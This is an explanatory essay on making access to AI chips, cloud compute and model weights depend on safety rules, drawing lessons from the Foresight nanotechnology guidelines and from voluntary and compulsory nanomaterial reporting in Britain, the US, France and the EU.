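# Making access to AI chips, cloud compute and model weights depend on safety rules

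## What it means to make supply depend on safety rules

Conditional supply means providing a good or service only to buyers who accept stated rules and keep them. For example, a pharmacist may sell a drug only on prescription. In artificial intelligence (AI), the goods are the specialised processors that run AI models, rented time on those processors, and the trained models themselves. The hope is that a developer who needs these things, and cannot easily get them elsewhere, will accept safety rules in exchange, such as having to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

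Most of the conditions now in force on AI goods are there for national security, chiefly to keep advanced chips away from a rival's armed forces. Making supply depend on safety rules is still largely a proposal. Some of the best evidence on how it might turn out comes from technologies whose suppliers tried something similar earlier, including nanotechnology and synthetic DNA.

### Who sets the conditions, and for whom

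A supplier can write a safety condition into its contracts. An industry group can agree on a shared condition, so that no member loses customers to another for being stricter. A funder can pay only for work that follows set rules. A government can put the condition into law and require suppliers to apply it to their customers, as it does with export licences. A supplier that catches a buyer breaking the rules can stop selling to it and perhaps sue, while a government can also fine, prosecute and confiscate.

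A safety condition may bind the company that buys the chips, the cloud firm that rents them out, the developer who rents them, or the state where the data centre stands. A condition set early in the supply chain, at the chip factory, needs to bind only a few companies. But those companies do not train AI models, so they would have to pass the condition on through two or three further contracts before it reached anyone whose conduct affected safety.

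An employee of the AI developer Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in Asterisk magazine, described how a full scheme might work. A registry would record the owner of every advanced chip, using the unique numbers that manufacturers already put on them, and would update the record at each sale. According to the essay, a government agency would most likely keep the registry, though an industry association or an independent watchdog could do so instead. Anyone with a large number of chips would register a big training run before starting it, stating what the model was, how its predecessor had done on tests and which tests would follow. A regulator would then check the run against the registration. Penalties could include fines, prosecution, confiscation of the chips or a forced stop to the run, and would have to come within weeks or months to be effective.

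Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, record the main objections to a policy closely related to conditional supply, requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models). Critics say licensing could shut out new competitors, centralise power, and let the licensed firms capture their regulator. These objections also apply to conditional supply in general, because whoever sets the conditions gains power over everyone who needs the good.

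### Safety conditions and security conditions

A safety condition concerns how the buyer develops and runs AI. It may require tests, safeguards against misuse, or reports when something goes wrong. A security condition concerns who gets the chips, compute or weights and what they use them for. For example, it may forbid the buyer to move chips out of a licensed building, pass them on to a barred user, or put them to military use. A company can meet every security condition and still train a model that nobody has tested.

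The United States has restricted the supply of chips and, separately, set safety rules for AI companies. The export restrictions of October 2022 barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations to slow China's technological and especially its military progress, and they included no safety rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not make anyone's supply of chips depend on those results.

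Some conditions belong to both families. The Asterisk essay suggests requiring AI companies and data centres to follow good cybersecurity practice to prevent model theft. This would keep models from both hostile states and people who would strip out their safeguards.

### Chips, cloud compute and weights

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to do the large volume of simple arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia. It costs about $25,000 and draws 700 watts, according to chip sales data from the research group Epoch AI. A developer of the most advanced models needs tens of thousands of such chips, linked by fast networks. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would use more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

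Few developers own machines on that scale. Most rent cloud compute, which means they send instructions over a network to chips in a provider's data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored in a large but ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own or a partner's servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send questions and receive answers without getting the file.

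### Why so few firms supply advanced chips

Each stage of making an advanced chip depends on equipment and know-how that took a very long time to build. The tightest bottleneck is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One machine can cost $300 million, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April 2026, and ASML expected to ship 60 of its best-selling EUV model that year. Nikon and Canon sell older types of machine, and a Chinese firm now does too, according to the trade site TechCentral.ie. Some analysts think these older machines could also produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

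TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses ASML's machines to make chips that other firms have designed. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures include cheap chips for televisions and laptops, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced chips, which was already about 90% in 2020. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies shared that market in the same quarter, with SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These shares add up to just over 100% because they are rounded.

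Chip design is somewhat less concentrated than it was. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of all AI compute on Epoch AI's estimate, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put the company's share at about three-fifths in November 2026. The figure of more than 90% often given in older accounts covers only graphics processors for data centres and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Measured in H100 equivalents, Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million and Google's at 976,000, with Google's making up roughly 22% of the total. AMD and Amazon each had about 5%, and Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had about 3%.

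Ownership of the finished chips has grown more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that Google held the most, mainly because of the chips it designs itself.

The leverage a condition gives depends on where in the supply chain it applies. A refusal by ASML or TSMC would leave almost no alternative, but neither company deals with AI developers as such. A cloud provider deals with them and can identify them, but a developer it turns away can try several others. A refusal by Nvidia alone would have little effect on Google, which could use chips of its own design, though it would still need another company to manufacture them.

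### What a supplier can still do after delivery

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be counted, few firms make them, and the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Of the four, this last property, which they call excludability, determines what happens to a condition after the supplier has delivered.

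Selling a chip gives the buyer the power to exclude others from using it. The seller can refuse later orders but ordinarily cannot cut off chips the buyer already has, which keep working for years. Their useful life is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their AI hardware over five or six years. One analyst, Brightman, argues from data on H100 profits that the hardware loses its economic value in about three years, while Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, stands by five to six, according to Fortune. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that the hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial.

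This problem shrinks as the stock of chips grows. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If that pace held, the chips in use today would make up 30% of the stock in a year and 9% in two years. A developer whose supplier cut it off would therefore keep its machines but quickly fall behind. That would be a serious threat to a company at the frontier, but hardly matter to one content to run the models it already has.

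A cloud provider keeps possession of the chips, so it can stop a training run partway through by closing the customer's account or unplugging the machine. It cannot take back anything the customer has already copied elsewhere, including the weights of fully trained models.

Conditions are hardest to enforce on model weights. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. A copy can run on relatively few chips, so an outsider has little chance of finding the computer running it, and a small amount of further training can make the model less safe. The supplier of a downloadable model therefore has only one good opportunity to apply a condition, before the download. If the owner hosts the model instead, the file never leaves the server, and the owner can cut off a customer as a cloud provider can.

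### Four tests for a scheme

Uptake is the share of the relevant suppliers or buyers that join a scheme. The number of members is a poor measure of it, because firms differ so much in size. A scheme that Nvidia joined would cover about three-fifths of AI compute, while one with twenty small chip designers and no Nvidia would cover almost none. Uptake also has no effect on the behavior of firms that already do what the rules ask.

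Members can defect by breaking the rules after joining, and outsiders can defect by staying out to win the business that members turn away. Stricter rules encourage the second kind of defection, because every customer that a careful supplier refuses is a potential sale for a less careful one.

Verification means that someone other than the regulated party checks whether it follows the rules. A company's own signed statement, or attestation, is not verification. Inspectors can count chips and see large data centres from the air, but it is harder to check what the chips are computing. Data centre owners would have to monitor their customers and distinguish AI work from other computing, which intrudes on privacy. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of their computations, which a regulator could compare with the run that the developer had registered.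 The Asterisk essay presents the method as promising but warns that parts of it are still open research problems and that it might leak trade secrets.

Coverage is the share of routes to a dangerous capability that the scheme reaches. A scheme can include every supplier and still have low coverage if people can get the same capability from chips sold years ago or from weights already on the internet. Some dangerous models may not need much compute. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Developers might also spread training over many small machines. The Asterisk essay estimates that matching the compute behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 10,000 laptops running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while the original training probably cost $4 million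 to $12 million. The essay calls this particular setup infeasible, but someone without access to suitable chips might accept a very inefficient method.

### When buyers comply and suppliers enforce

A small model illustrates how these factors affect one another. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Let V be the value to a buyer of having access to the good, and c the cost of complying with the safety rules. Let A be the value of the outside option, the best alternative if the supplier refuses, and p the chance that the supplier or an inspector finds a breach and punishes it by ending access. A buyer who complies ends up with V − c. A buyer who cheats keeps V with probability 1 − p and drops to A with probability p, which on average comes to V − p(V − A). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

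c ≤ p(V − A).

Suppose access is worth 100 to the buyer, the outside option (A) is worth 60, and the chance of getting caught (p) is one in four. Cheating then yields 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90 on average, so the buyer will accept rules that cost up to 10. If a rival supplier then offers a product nearly as good, raising A to 90, cheating yields 97.5 and the buyer will accept a cost of only 2.5. The limit falls by three-quarters even though the rules and inspections are the same. Better inspection could bring it back to 10 only by catching every cheater (p = 1).

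If a buyer caught cheating also pays a fine F, the condition becomes c ≤ p(V − A + F). In the second case, a fine of 30 brings the limit back to 10 with the original one-in-four chance of detection. A fine is the main thing a government can add to a supplier's refusal. For downloaded model weights it is nearly the only thing, because a buyer who has a copy keeps V whatever the supplier does. The limit is then pF, which is zero without a fine.

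The model leaves out a lot, including buyers' concern for their reputations and future dealings. An outside option that is poor today may also be good in two years, partly because refusals give rivals a reason to improve it. Sastry and colleagues report this worry that American export controls might speed up China's effort to build its own chip industry, though others reply that China was already pursuing that aim.

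A supplier will enforce a condition only if the business it would lose to less strict rivals is worth less to it than the liability, penalties or reputational harm it would avoid. When demand exceeds supply, the loss can be small. TSMC's advanced production lines are fully booked, so if it turned a customer away, it could sell that capacity to another. A cloud provider would lose much more by cutting off its largest tenant for breaking the rules. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and any provider that shut it out would lose its share of that spending to a competitor. A law that binds all the competitors reduces this loss and adds a penalty for ignoring violations, but a supplier in a country without the law can still take the customer.

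## The Foresight guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, 1999 to 2006

In February 1999, twelve people met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. Under their plan, only developers who accepted the rules would get the tools. The technology has never been built, so no supplier has had occasion to refuse a buyer who did not accept the rules. The record consists of the plan, which the drafters kept revising until 2006, and a few endorsements.

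### Molecular manufacturing and self-copying machines

Molecular manufacturing would build products by joining individual atoms and molecules, whereas most manufacturing cuts, casts or presses a lump of material into shape. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1981. In 1986 he called a device that could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern an "assembler", according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*.

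Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compares an assembler to a computer-driven loom many times smaller than a full stop. Its arms would follow a program, picking up atoms and pressing them together until they bonded. A single assembler could make almost nothing, so useful production would need vast numbers working side by side.

Proponents hoped to get those numbers by having assemblers build more assemblers. In a January 2000 talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Neil Jacobstein said he expected this self-copying to make industrial production very cheap. He predicted surgical tools small enough to repair cells, and building materials that would have fifty times the tensile strength of titanium alloys and cost 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. He said researchers polled informally would usually expect the technology to arrive between 2010 and 2020.

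Self-copying was also the main source of fear. A machine that could copy itself from materials found in nature might escape from a laboratory and turn everything around it into more machines, an outcome known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine in April 2000 that researchers might have to give up some lines of work. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Reynolds was less worried about accidents. He cited an analysis by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, which found that grey goo was virtually impossible to produce by accident and quite difficult to produce on purpose. Reynolds thought the real problem was people who would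 use the technology to do harm in other ways.

### The Monterey workshop

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop. Foresight is a nonprofit founded in 1986 in response to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing is a research foundation that Jacobstein chaired. Drexler and Jacobstein took part, as did Foresight's president Christine Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, and Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. According to Reynolds, the group included people from science, defence, environmental work and law.

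The participants wanted the organisations that paid for nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein also hoped that early self-regulation would prevent hasty government rules. The group revised its draft for more than a year and was still debating whether it was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Foresight published the first public version, version 3.7, in June 2000.

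### Restricted tools and unrestricted products

In the June 2000 text, the Foresight Institute proposed restricting the distribution of molecular manufacturing "development capability", whenever possible, to "responsible actors that have agreed to use the Guidelines". Willingness to self-regulate would be one condition for access to advanced forms of the technology. Governments, companies and individuals who refused or failed to follow the rules would, if possible, face a competitive disadvantage, with poorer access to intellectual property, technology and markets. The products would remain available to everyone unless this threatened global security.

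Tools and products are treated differently because a finished product does one job, while a general-purpose tool can make a medicine, a weapon or another tool. Reynolds draws the same contrast between a personal computer, which its owner can reprogram, and the chip inside a toaster.

The guidelines named no supplier that would restrict access, no body to decide which actors were responsible, and no procedure for taking access away. In a draft of the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) admitted there were "obvious difficulties" in agreeing on who counted as responsible.

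Some of the design rules would have let a supplier keep some control over its customers after delivery. The guidelines suggested devices that needed an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, that copied themselves only while receiving a broadcast signal, or that stopped working on a set date. These features were meant to prevent runaway copying, but whoever controlled the vitamin or the signal could also have cut off a customer who broke the rules. Without such features, a self-copying tool would have been about as hard to control as downloaded model weights, because the buyer could make more and pass them on.

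### The 2004 scorecards

In version 4, published in October 2004, the Foresight Institute restricted only self-replicating development capability. Specialised machines that could not copy themselves were exempt unless their abilities posed a specific risk. The change followed a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying assemblers. They wrote that small specialised machines could work together in a factory, like robots on an assembly line, and that a machine taken out of the factory would be inert.

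This made the restriction easier to justify to industry but reduced its coverage. In his 2006 draft, Jacobstein wrote that the main risk of such factories was what they would produce, which could include large quantities of cheap and very strong conventional weapons. A developer might never need a self-copying machine to make them. It is also unclear how the 2004 rules would have treated a general-purpose factory, because they restricted self-copying systems and exempted specialised ones.

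Under the new version, developers who wanted to use advanced forms of the technology would also have to open their work to verification by third-party inspectors, who would protect their trade secrets. In 2000 the drafters had mentioned random inspections only as a possible addition to future versions.

Jacobstein rewrote the whole document as three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments, after noticing that self-assessment was becoming standard in corporate quality programmes. Users would give themselves 0 to 5 points on each item, up to a total of 40 each for professionals and industry and 55 for governments. There was no pass mark, and nobody would check the scores. The requirement for outside inspections was part of an item on the government scorecard, so a government that required none could give itself a zero there and still report 50 points out of 55.

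### The precedent of the recombinant DNA rules

The drafters modelled their work on the rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Berg began work on an experiment involving tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some colleagues feared it might create an infectious form of cancer, and Berg agreed to defer it. In 1974 leading scientists called publicly for a moratorium on the most worrying kinds of research. Their colleagues generally observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced more detailed precautions. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines for the work it funded.

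Foresight stressed that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. Reynolds reports that many companies did the same, and that standard licensing agreements required licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Those agreements are a working example of conditional supply, because a firm had to accept the safety rules to use someone else's invention.

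The NIH precedent supports the Foresight scheme less well than the drafters suggested. University laboratories needed NIH's money and could not easily replace it, but Foresight had nothing that developers needed. NIH also relaxed its rules as experience showed the early fears to be exaggerated, which made compliance easier. If the danger was small, the absence of disasters is weak evidence that the rules prevented any.

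The NIH guidelines were also mainly a defence against accidents, relying on secure laboratories and on organisms that could not survive outside them. Reynolds called biotechnology's professional self-regulation the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century, but he thought the main danger from nanotechnology was deliberate abuse. Someone planning an attack would have no reason to submit the plan for review.

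### The argument about the last 0.01%

The drafters argued against banning molecular nanotechnology. They reasoned that a 100% effective ban could in theory remove the risk, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Reynolds makes the same argument and adds that if the evaders were rogue states, they would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack the means to defend themselves. He expected evasion to be easy because researchers could build the microscopes they needed in their own laboratories, without conspicuous plants like those that enrich uranium.

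These percentages are illustrations, not estimates, and the argument depends on who evades the ban. Suppose 10,000 teams are working on the technology and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in any year. Without a ban, at least one team will almost certainly succeed within the first year. If a ban stops all but one team, the chance of success over twenty years is only about 2%. But if the remaining team is a well-funded state programme with a one-in-ten chance each year, the chance over twenty years is 88%. A ban that stops 99.99% of teams could therefore be nearly as good as a perfect one or nearly useless.

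In his 2006 draft, Jacobstein wrote that states had violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale from the start, while international cooperation had partly succeeded in limiting nuclear weapons, whose raw materials are scarce. He thought mature nanotechnology would be closer to the biological case, because it could run on carbon, which is available everywhere.

Later events suggest that the drafters overestimated what a lone evader could do. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that the proposed structures might be readily built, but only with tools that did not yet exist, and that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually achieve. Two decades later nobody has built an assembler, although no ban has prevented it. If the whole field could not build one openly, a small group working in secret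 would probably have failed too.

The argument that a single evader can defeat a ban also counts against the drafters' own access clause, because a single customer who leaks a self-copying tool can defeat a restriction on distribution. The drafters' best reply is that conditional access, unlike a ban, lets careful developers stay ahead and prepare defences. Jacobstein proposed an artificial "immune system" of machines that would detect and disable hostile ones, but he conceded that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

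This reply works only if careful developers accept the conditions, which is a reason to keep them light. The drafters warned repeatedly that people would ignore rules they found too restrictive or take their research underground. Reynolds adds that regulators tend not to enforce very strict rules. In his example, the standards for toxic chemicals were so demanding that the US workplace safety agency controlled only a tiny minority of the suspect substances.

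### Who endorsed the guidelines

The recorded endorsements of the Foresight guidelines come almost entirely from people and organisations already involved in preparing them. Foresight released the guidelines in June 2000 with instructions for endorsing them (Foresight Institute, *Nanotech safety guidelines released*), but no list of endorsers appears to survive. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) quotes only one company in support, the early nanotechnology firm Zyvex, and two of its senior scientists had helped prepare the text. Freitas and Merkle supported an earlier version of the guidelines in a 2004 book, but Merkle had helped write them and Freitas had reviewed them.

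Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, wanted agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before funding advanced nanotechnology. This would have given the scheme some of the leverage that NIH had. A law of December 2003 authorised nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research and development, but there is no sign that any agency adopted his idea.

The guidelines reached policymakers. Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and the Foresight Institute released version 6 on the day one of its associates addressed a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology. Jacobstein believed that the project had started a discussion, but he acknowledged that talking openly about long-term risks and possible regulation of industry had "made acceptance difficult". A company selling nanoparticles in 2000 probably saw little benefit in endorsing guidelines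 about runaway machines.

Even a long list of signatures would have been little evidence of whether the scheme could work, because nobody had an assembler to sell. Signing did not require a supplier to turn away a customer or a developer to give up a profitable project. The access clauses did not cover the nanotechnology that companies were selling, such as the particles in sunblock and coatings. Governments tried to learn about those products through reporting schemes instead.

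## Voluntary and compulsory reporting of nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Unlike the self-copying machines covered by the Foresight guidelines, nanomaterials were already on sale by the mid-2000s, in products such as sunscreen, paint, stain-free clothing and sports equipment.

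The British government in 2006 and the American government in 2008 asked companies to report which nanomaterials they handled and what they knew about the risks. A company that ignored the request could keep selling, so the response shows how much companies report voluntarily when market access doesn't depend on it. France, the United States and the European Union later made reporting compulsory.

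### Why regulators wanted the data

Some substances become stronger, lighter or more reactive at the nanoscale. These changes are useful to manufacturers but may also make a familiar substance harmful. Carbon nanotubes, which are minute cylinders of carbon, share some physical features with asbestos. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that some forms could cause reactions similar to those caused by some asbestos fibres. UK Government (2009) cited this work in a reply to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body. The government said there was no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone, but accepted that they might.

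Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it manufactures a new chemical. But EPA identifies a chemical by its molecules, regardless of particle size, so a company that began making a long-established chemical as nanoparticles did not have to notify EPA. Carbon nanotubes were an exception, because EPA considered them a different chemical from graphite and other forms of carbon.

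### The British scheme

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006, inviting manufacturers, importers, users and researchers to send in whatever data they already had. Some consultation respondents had asked for compulsory reporting from the outset, so that a representative range of companies would take part. Defra (2006) answered that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify compulsion. But the scheme was one of its main ways of gathering that evidence, so a poor response would leave it with little more than it had at the start.

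The response was poor. Defra had received nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from universities (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total rose to 11 by the end of that year and eventually reached 13.

Respondents to the consultation had warned that companies would not hand over data that might help a competitor, and one thought the long list of requested data would put companies off. Defra promised confidentiality and told companies they did not have to fill in every field. In July 2007 a government advisory committee found that the scheme's literature needed to explain more clearly what the scheme was for and what data it sought (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). Defra began revising the guidance and later offered companies help by telephone or in person. Only four more submissions followed,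 which suggests that confusing paperwork was not the main obstacle.

The Royal Commission recommended compulsory reporting. In its 2009 reply, the government favoured a revised version of the scheme. It said it would reconsider making reporting compulsory if the revised scheme was voluntary and industry again failed to respond. The government also mentioned AssuredNano, a private accreditation scheme for producers of nanomaterials, but did not say how many had joined.

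### EPA's stewardship programme

EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, two and a half years after its first public meeting on the idea. In the programme's basic part, companies would send EPA the information they already had on each material's properties, hazards, uses and human exposure, and on their own precautions. In the in-depth part, they would sponsor new tests on representative materials under a plan worked out with the agency.

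To promote the programme, EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone and in meetings, and gave presentations at over 30 conferences and other gatherings, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By the July deadline for the basic part, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. EPA accepted late submissions, and by 8 December 2008 it had reports from 29 submitters on 123 materials. Seven more had promised to report.

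The submitters included some of the largest chemical companies, such as BASF, Dow and DuPont, but none of these joined the in-depth part. Only SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies did. They offered carbon nanotubes and one other carbon nanoparticle for testing. Since EPA already reviewed nanotubes as new chemicals and could require tests of them, nanotube producers may have had less to lose by volunteering than other companies.

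Before the launch, EPA had estimated that 180 companies would make 240 submissions to the basic part and that 15 would join the in-depth part, according to Chemistry World's *Fewer companies than expected sign up to voluntary programme*. An EPA spokesman said these were maximum figures that the agency had needed for a legally required estimate of paperwork and had never meant as a test of success. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, said it had warned EPA in 2007 that the numbers were too high. It blamed the low turnout on companies' uncertainty about what they would be committing to.

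The incentives to volunteer were also weak. A firm that stayed out kept its whole market, so its outside option was as good as taking part. In the model from the first section, V − A was zero, and the firm had no commercial reason to accept any burden. Reporting took a nontrivial amount of work, as EPA later estimated that one report under its compulsory rule would take a company about 107 hours. The companies that did volunteer must have had other motives, such as good relations with the regulator or a wish to influence future rules.

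### How EPA estimated what was missing

EPA had no complete list of the nanomaterials on the American market, so it compiled one from two outside databases. Nanowerk, a company that catalogues nanomaterials for sale, supplied 2,084 entries. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, had an inventory of 606 consumer products whose makers appeared to claim they contained nanomaterials. EPA could at least partly identify the nanomaterial in 467 of these products.

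The agency then had to decide which materials were in commercial use. It counted a chemical from Nanowerk's list only if the database showed at least five product forms, because suppliers often made the rarer ones to order or for research. For the Wilson Center's inventory, one product was enough. EPA also left out new chemicals such as carbon nanotubes. That left 91 established chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Submitters had reported on 28 of them, but for 13 of those they described only research and development.

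The gap was wider when EPA counted individual materials. One chemical can come in many forms, and EPA counted 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre particles of the same titanium dioxide as two materials. By this count, companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on the market.

That figure is rough. Both databases relied on unchecked descriptions from manufacturers, and Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones. EPA included foreign suppliers because their goods might be imported, and the databases also covered cosmetics and pesticides, many of which fall outside the Toxic Substances Control Act. All this probably made the programme's coverage look worse than it was, as did the cut-off date, because the comparison used only the 106 materials that companies had reported by 1 September 2008. But the Wilson Center's inventory probably missed products whose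 makers did not advertise their nanomaterials. Even if EPA's list was twice as long as it should have been, companies would still have failed to report about 80% of the market.

EPA also could not tell whether participants had reported everything they made. A company could join, describe one harmless material and omit the rest. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had predicted this problem. In 2008 it pointed out that many submissions covered a single material, although most of the companies probably used several.

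### Why EPA called it a success

EPA nevertheless called the programme successful in the interim report. It said that in less than a year it had received a large amount of data that it would not otherwise have had, including details of how companies protected people from exposure. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had selected for international safety testing. The programme also helped EPA identify several companies that needed to notify it about their carbon nanotubes or similar materials.

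According to the same report, very few submissions to the programme included studies of toxicity or of what happens to a material in the environment. EPA wrote that the low turnout for the in-depth part suggested that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials."

Richard Denison, an Environmental Defense Fund scientist who had sat on the committee that advised EPA on the programme, said in the group's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that EPA had "squandered precious time". He said the committee had told the agency more than three years earlier to start preparing compulsory measures at once, because voluntary reporting would not be enough. His group also complained that companies had kept much of their information from the public by labelling it confidential.

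Denison's criticism is the more convincing. EPA set up the programme to give its regulatory decisions a firmer scientific basis, but it learned a good deal about what some companies made and little about whether those materials were dangerous. In April 2009, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Reaction to lack of industry data contributions in the voluntary Nanoscale Materials*, the agency said that the data were not robust enough for any general conclusion about the hazards of nanomaterials.

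### France's compulsory register

Since 2013 France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to report it to a national register, R-Nano. The register received 52,000 reports between 2013 and 2017, covering more than 400,000 tonnes of material a year, according to *Nanomaterials*, a review by ANSES, the French health and safety agency that manages it. The number of reports is not directly comparable with the 123 materials in the American programme, because a manufacturer and several distributors may all report the same substance, but the difference is far too large for double counting to explain.

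ANSES found that 90% of the data characterising the materials, such as particle size and surface area, were unusable, and that only 10% of the reports correctly described how the material was used. It attributed much of this to exemptions that the authorities had granted at the start to make reporting easier. A company could therefore meet its obligation by filing a poor report. ANSES recommended ending the exemptions and considering a system to check the data.

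### Registration under EU law

The European Union went further and made registration a condition of sale. REACH, its main law on chemicals, has required specific data on nanomaterials since 1 January 2020. A company may not make or import a nanomaterial covered by the law without a valid registration.

By that date, the European Chemicals Agency had received submissions for only 36 substances, although it had expected about 300, the legal news site JD Supra reported. Half the submissions failed a completeness check. The agency reminded companies that unregistered nanomaterials were on the market illegally, and it offered them a webinar and better guidance. A ban on unregistered sales gives companies little reason to register if they can keep selling the goods anyway.

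The agency based its estimate partly on the French register and a similar Belgian one, so those compulsory reports helped reveal the gap even though many of them were poor. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, the pigment industry's association, Eurocolour, claimed that 30% of the pigments, dyes and fillers on the European list were there by mistake. Even if the same share of the whole estimate were mistaken, companies would have registered only about 17% of the substances.

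The quality of the registrations was still in dispute five years later. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025), German authorities concluded that many still lacked the required data. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), which represent pigment makers, replied that there were no gaps. They argued that many of these "nanomaterials" were pigments used for decades or centuries, and that older safety studies still applied to them. The German authorities acknowledged that scientists still lack standard test methods suited to nanomaterials, a problem that stricter enforcement would not solve.

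### EPA's compulsory rule

EPA proposed a compulsory reporting rule in April 2015 and published the final version in January 2017, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). The rule took effect that August, twelve years after the first public meeting on the voluntary programme. Companies must report each nanomaterial once, giving its identity, production volume, uses and any health and safety data they have. They do not have to run new tests, and some small companies are exempt.

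Making reporting compulsory in the United States did little to increase the number of companies that reported. EPA had expected 285 reports a year but received 27 in the three years to August 2023, according to its *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*. Only 37 companies had reported since 2017, compared with the 29 companies and associations that volunteered in 2008. Some of the shortfall arose because companies do not have to report a material again if they have already notified EPA of it as a new chemical. As for the rest, either EPA greatly overestimated the number of reportable materials or many companies ignored the rule.

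EPA has had more influence over nanomaterials that count as new chemicals, because a company must notify the agency before it starts production. Companies have notified EPA of more than 275 since 2005. The agency has allowed production of some only if the manufacturer limits their uses, gives workers protective equipment or carries out safety tests. This is a form of conditional supply, and it has produced the kind of testing that only four companies volunteered for in 2008. It still depends on companies notifying EPA, and information from the voluntary programme helped the agency identify several that had failed to do so.

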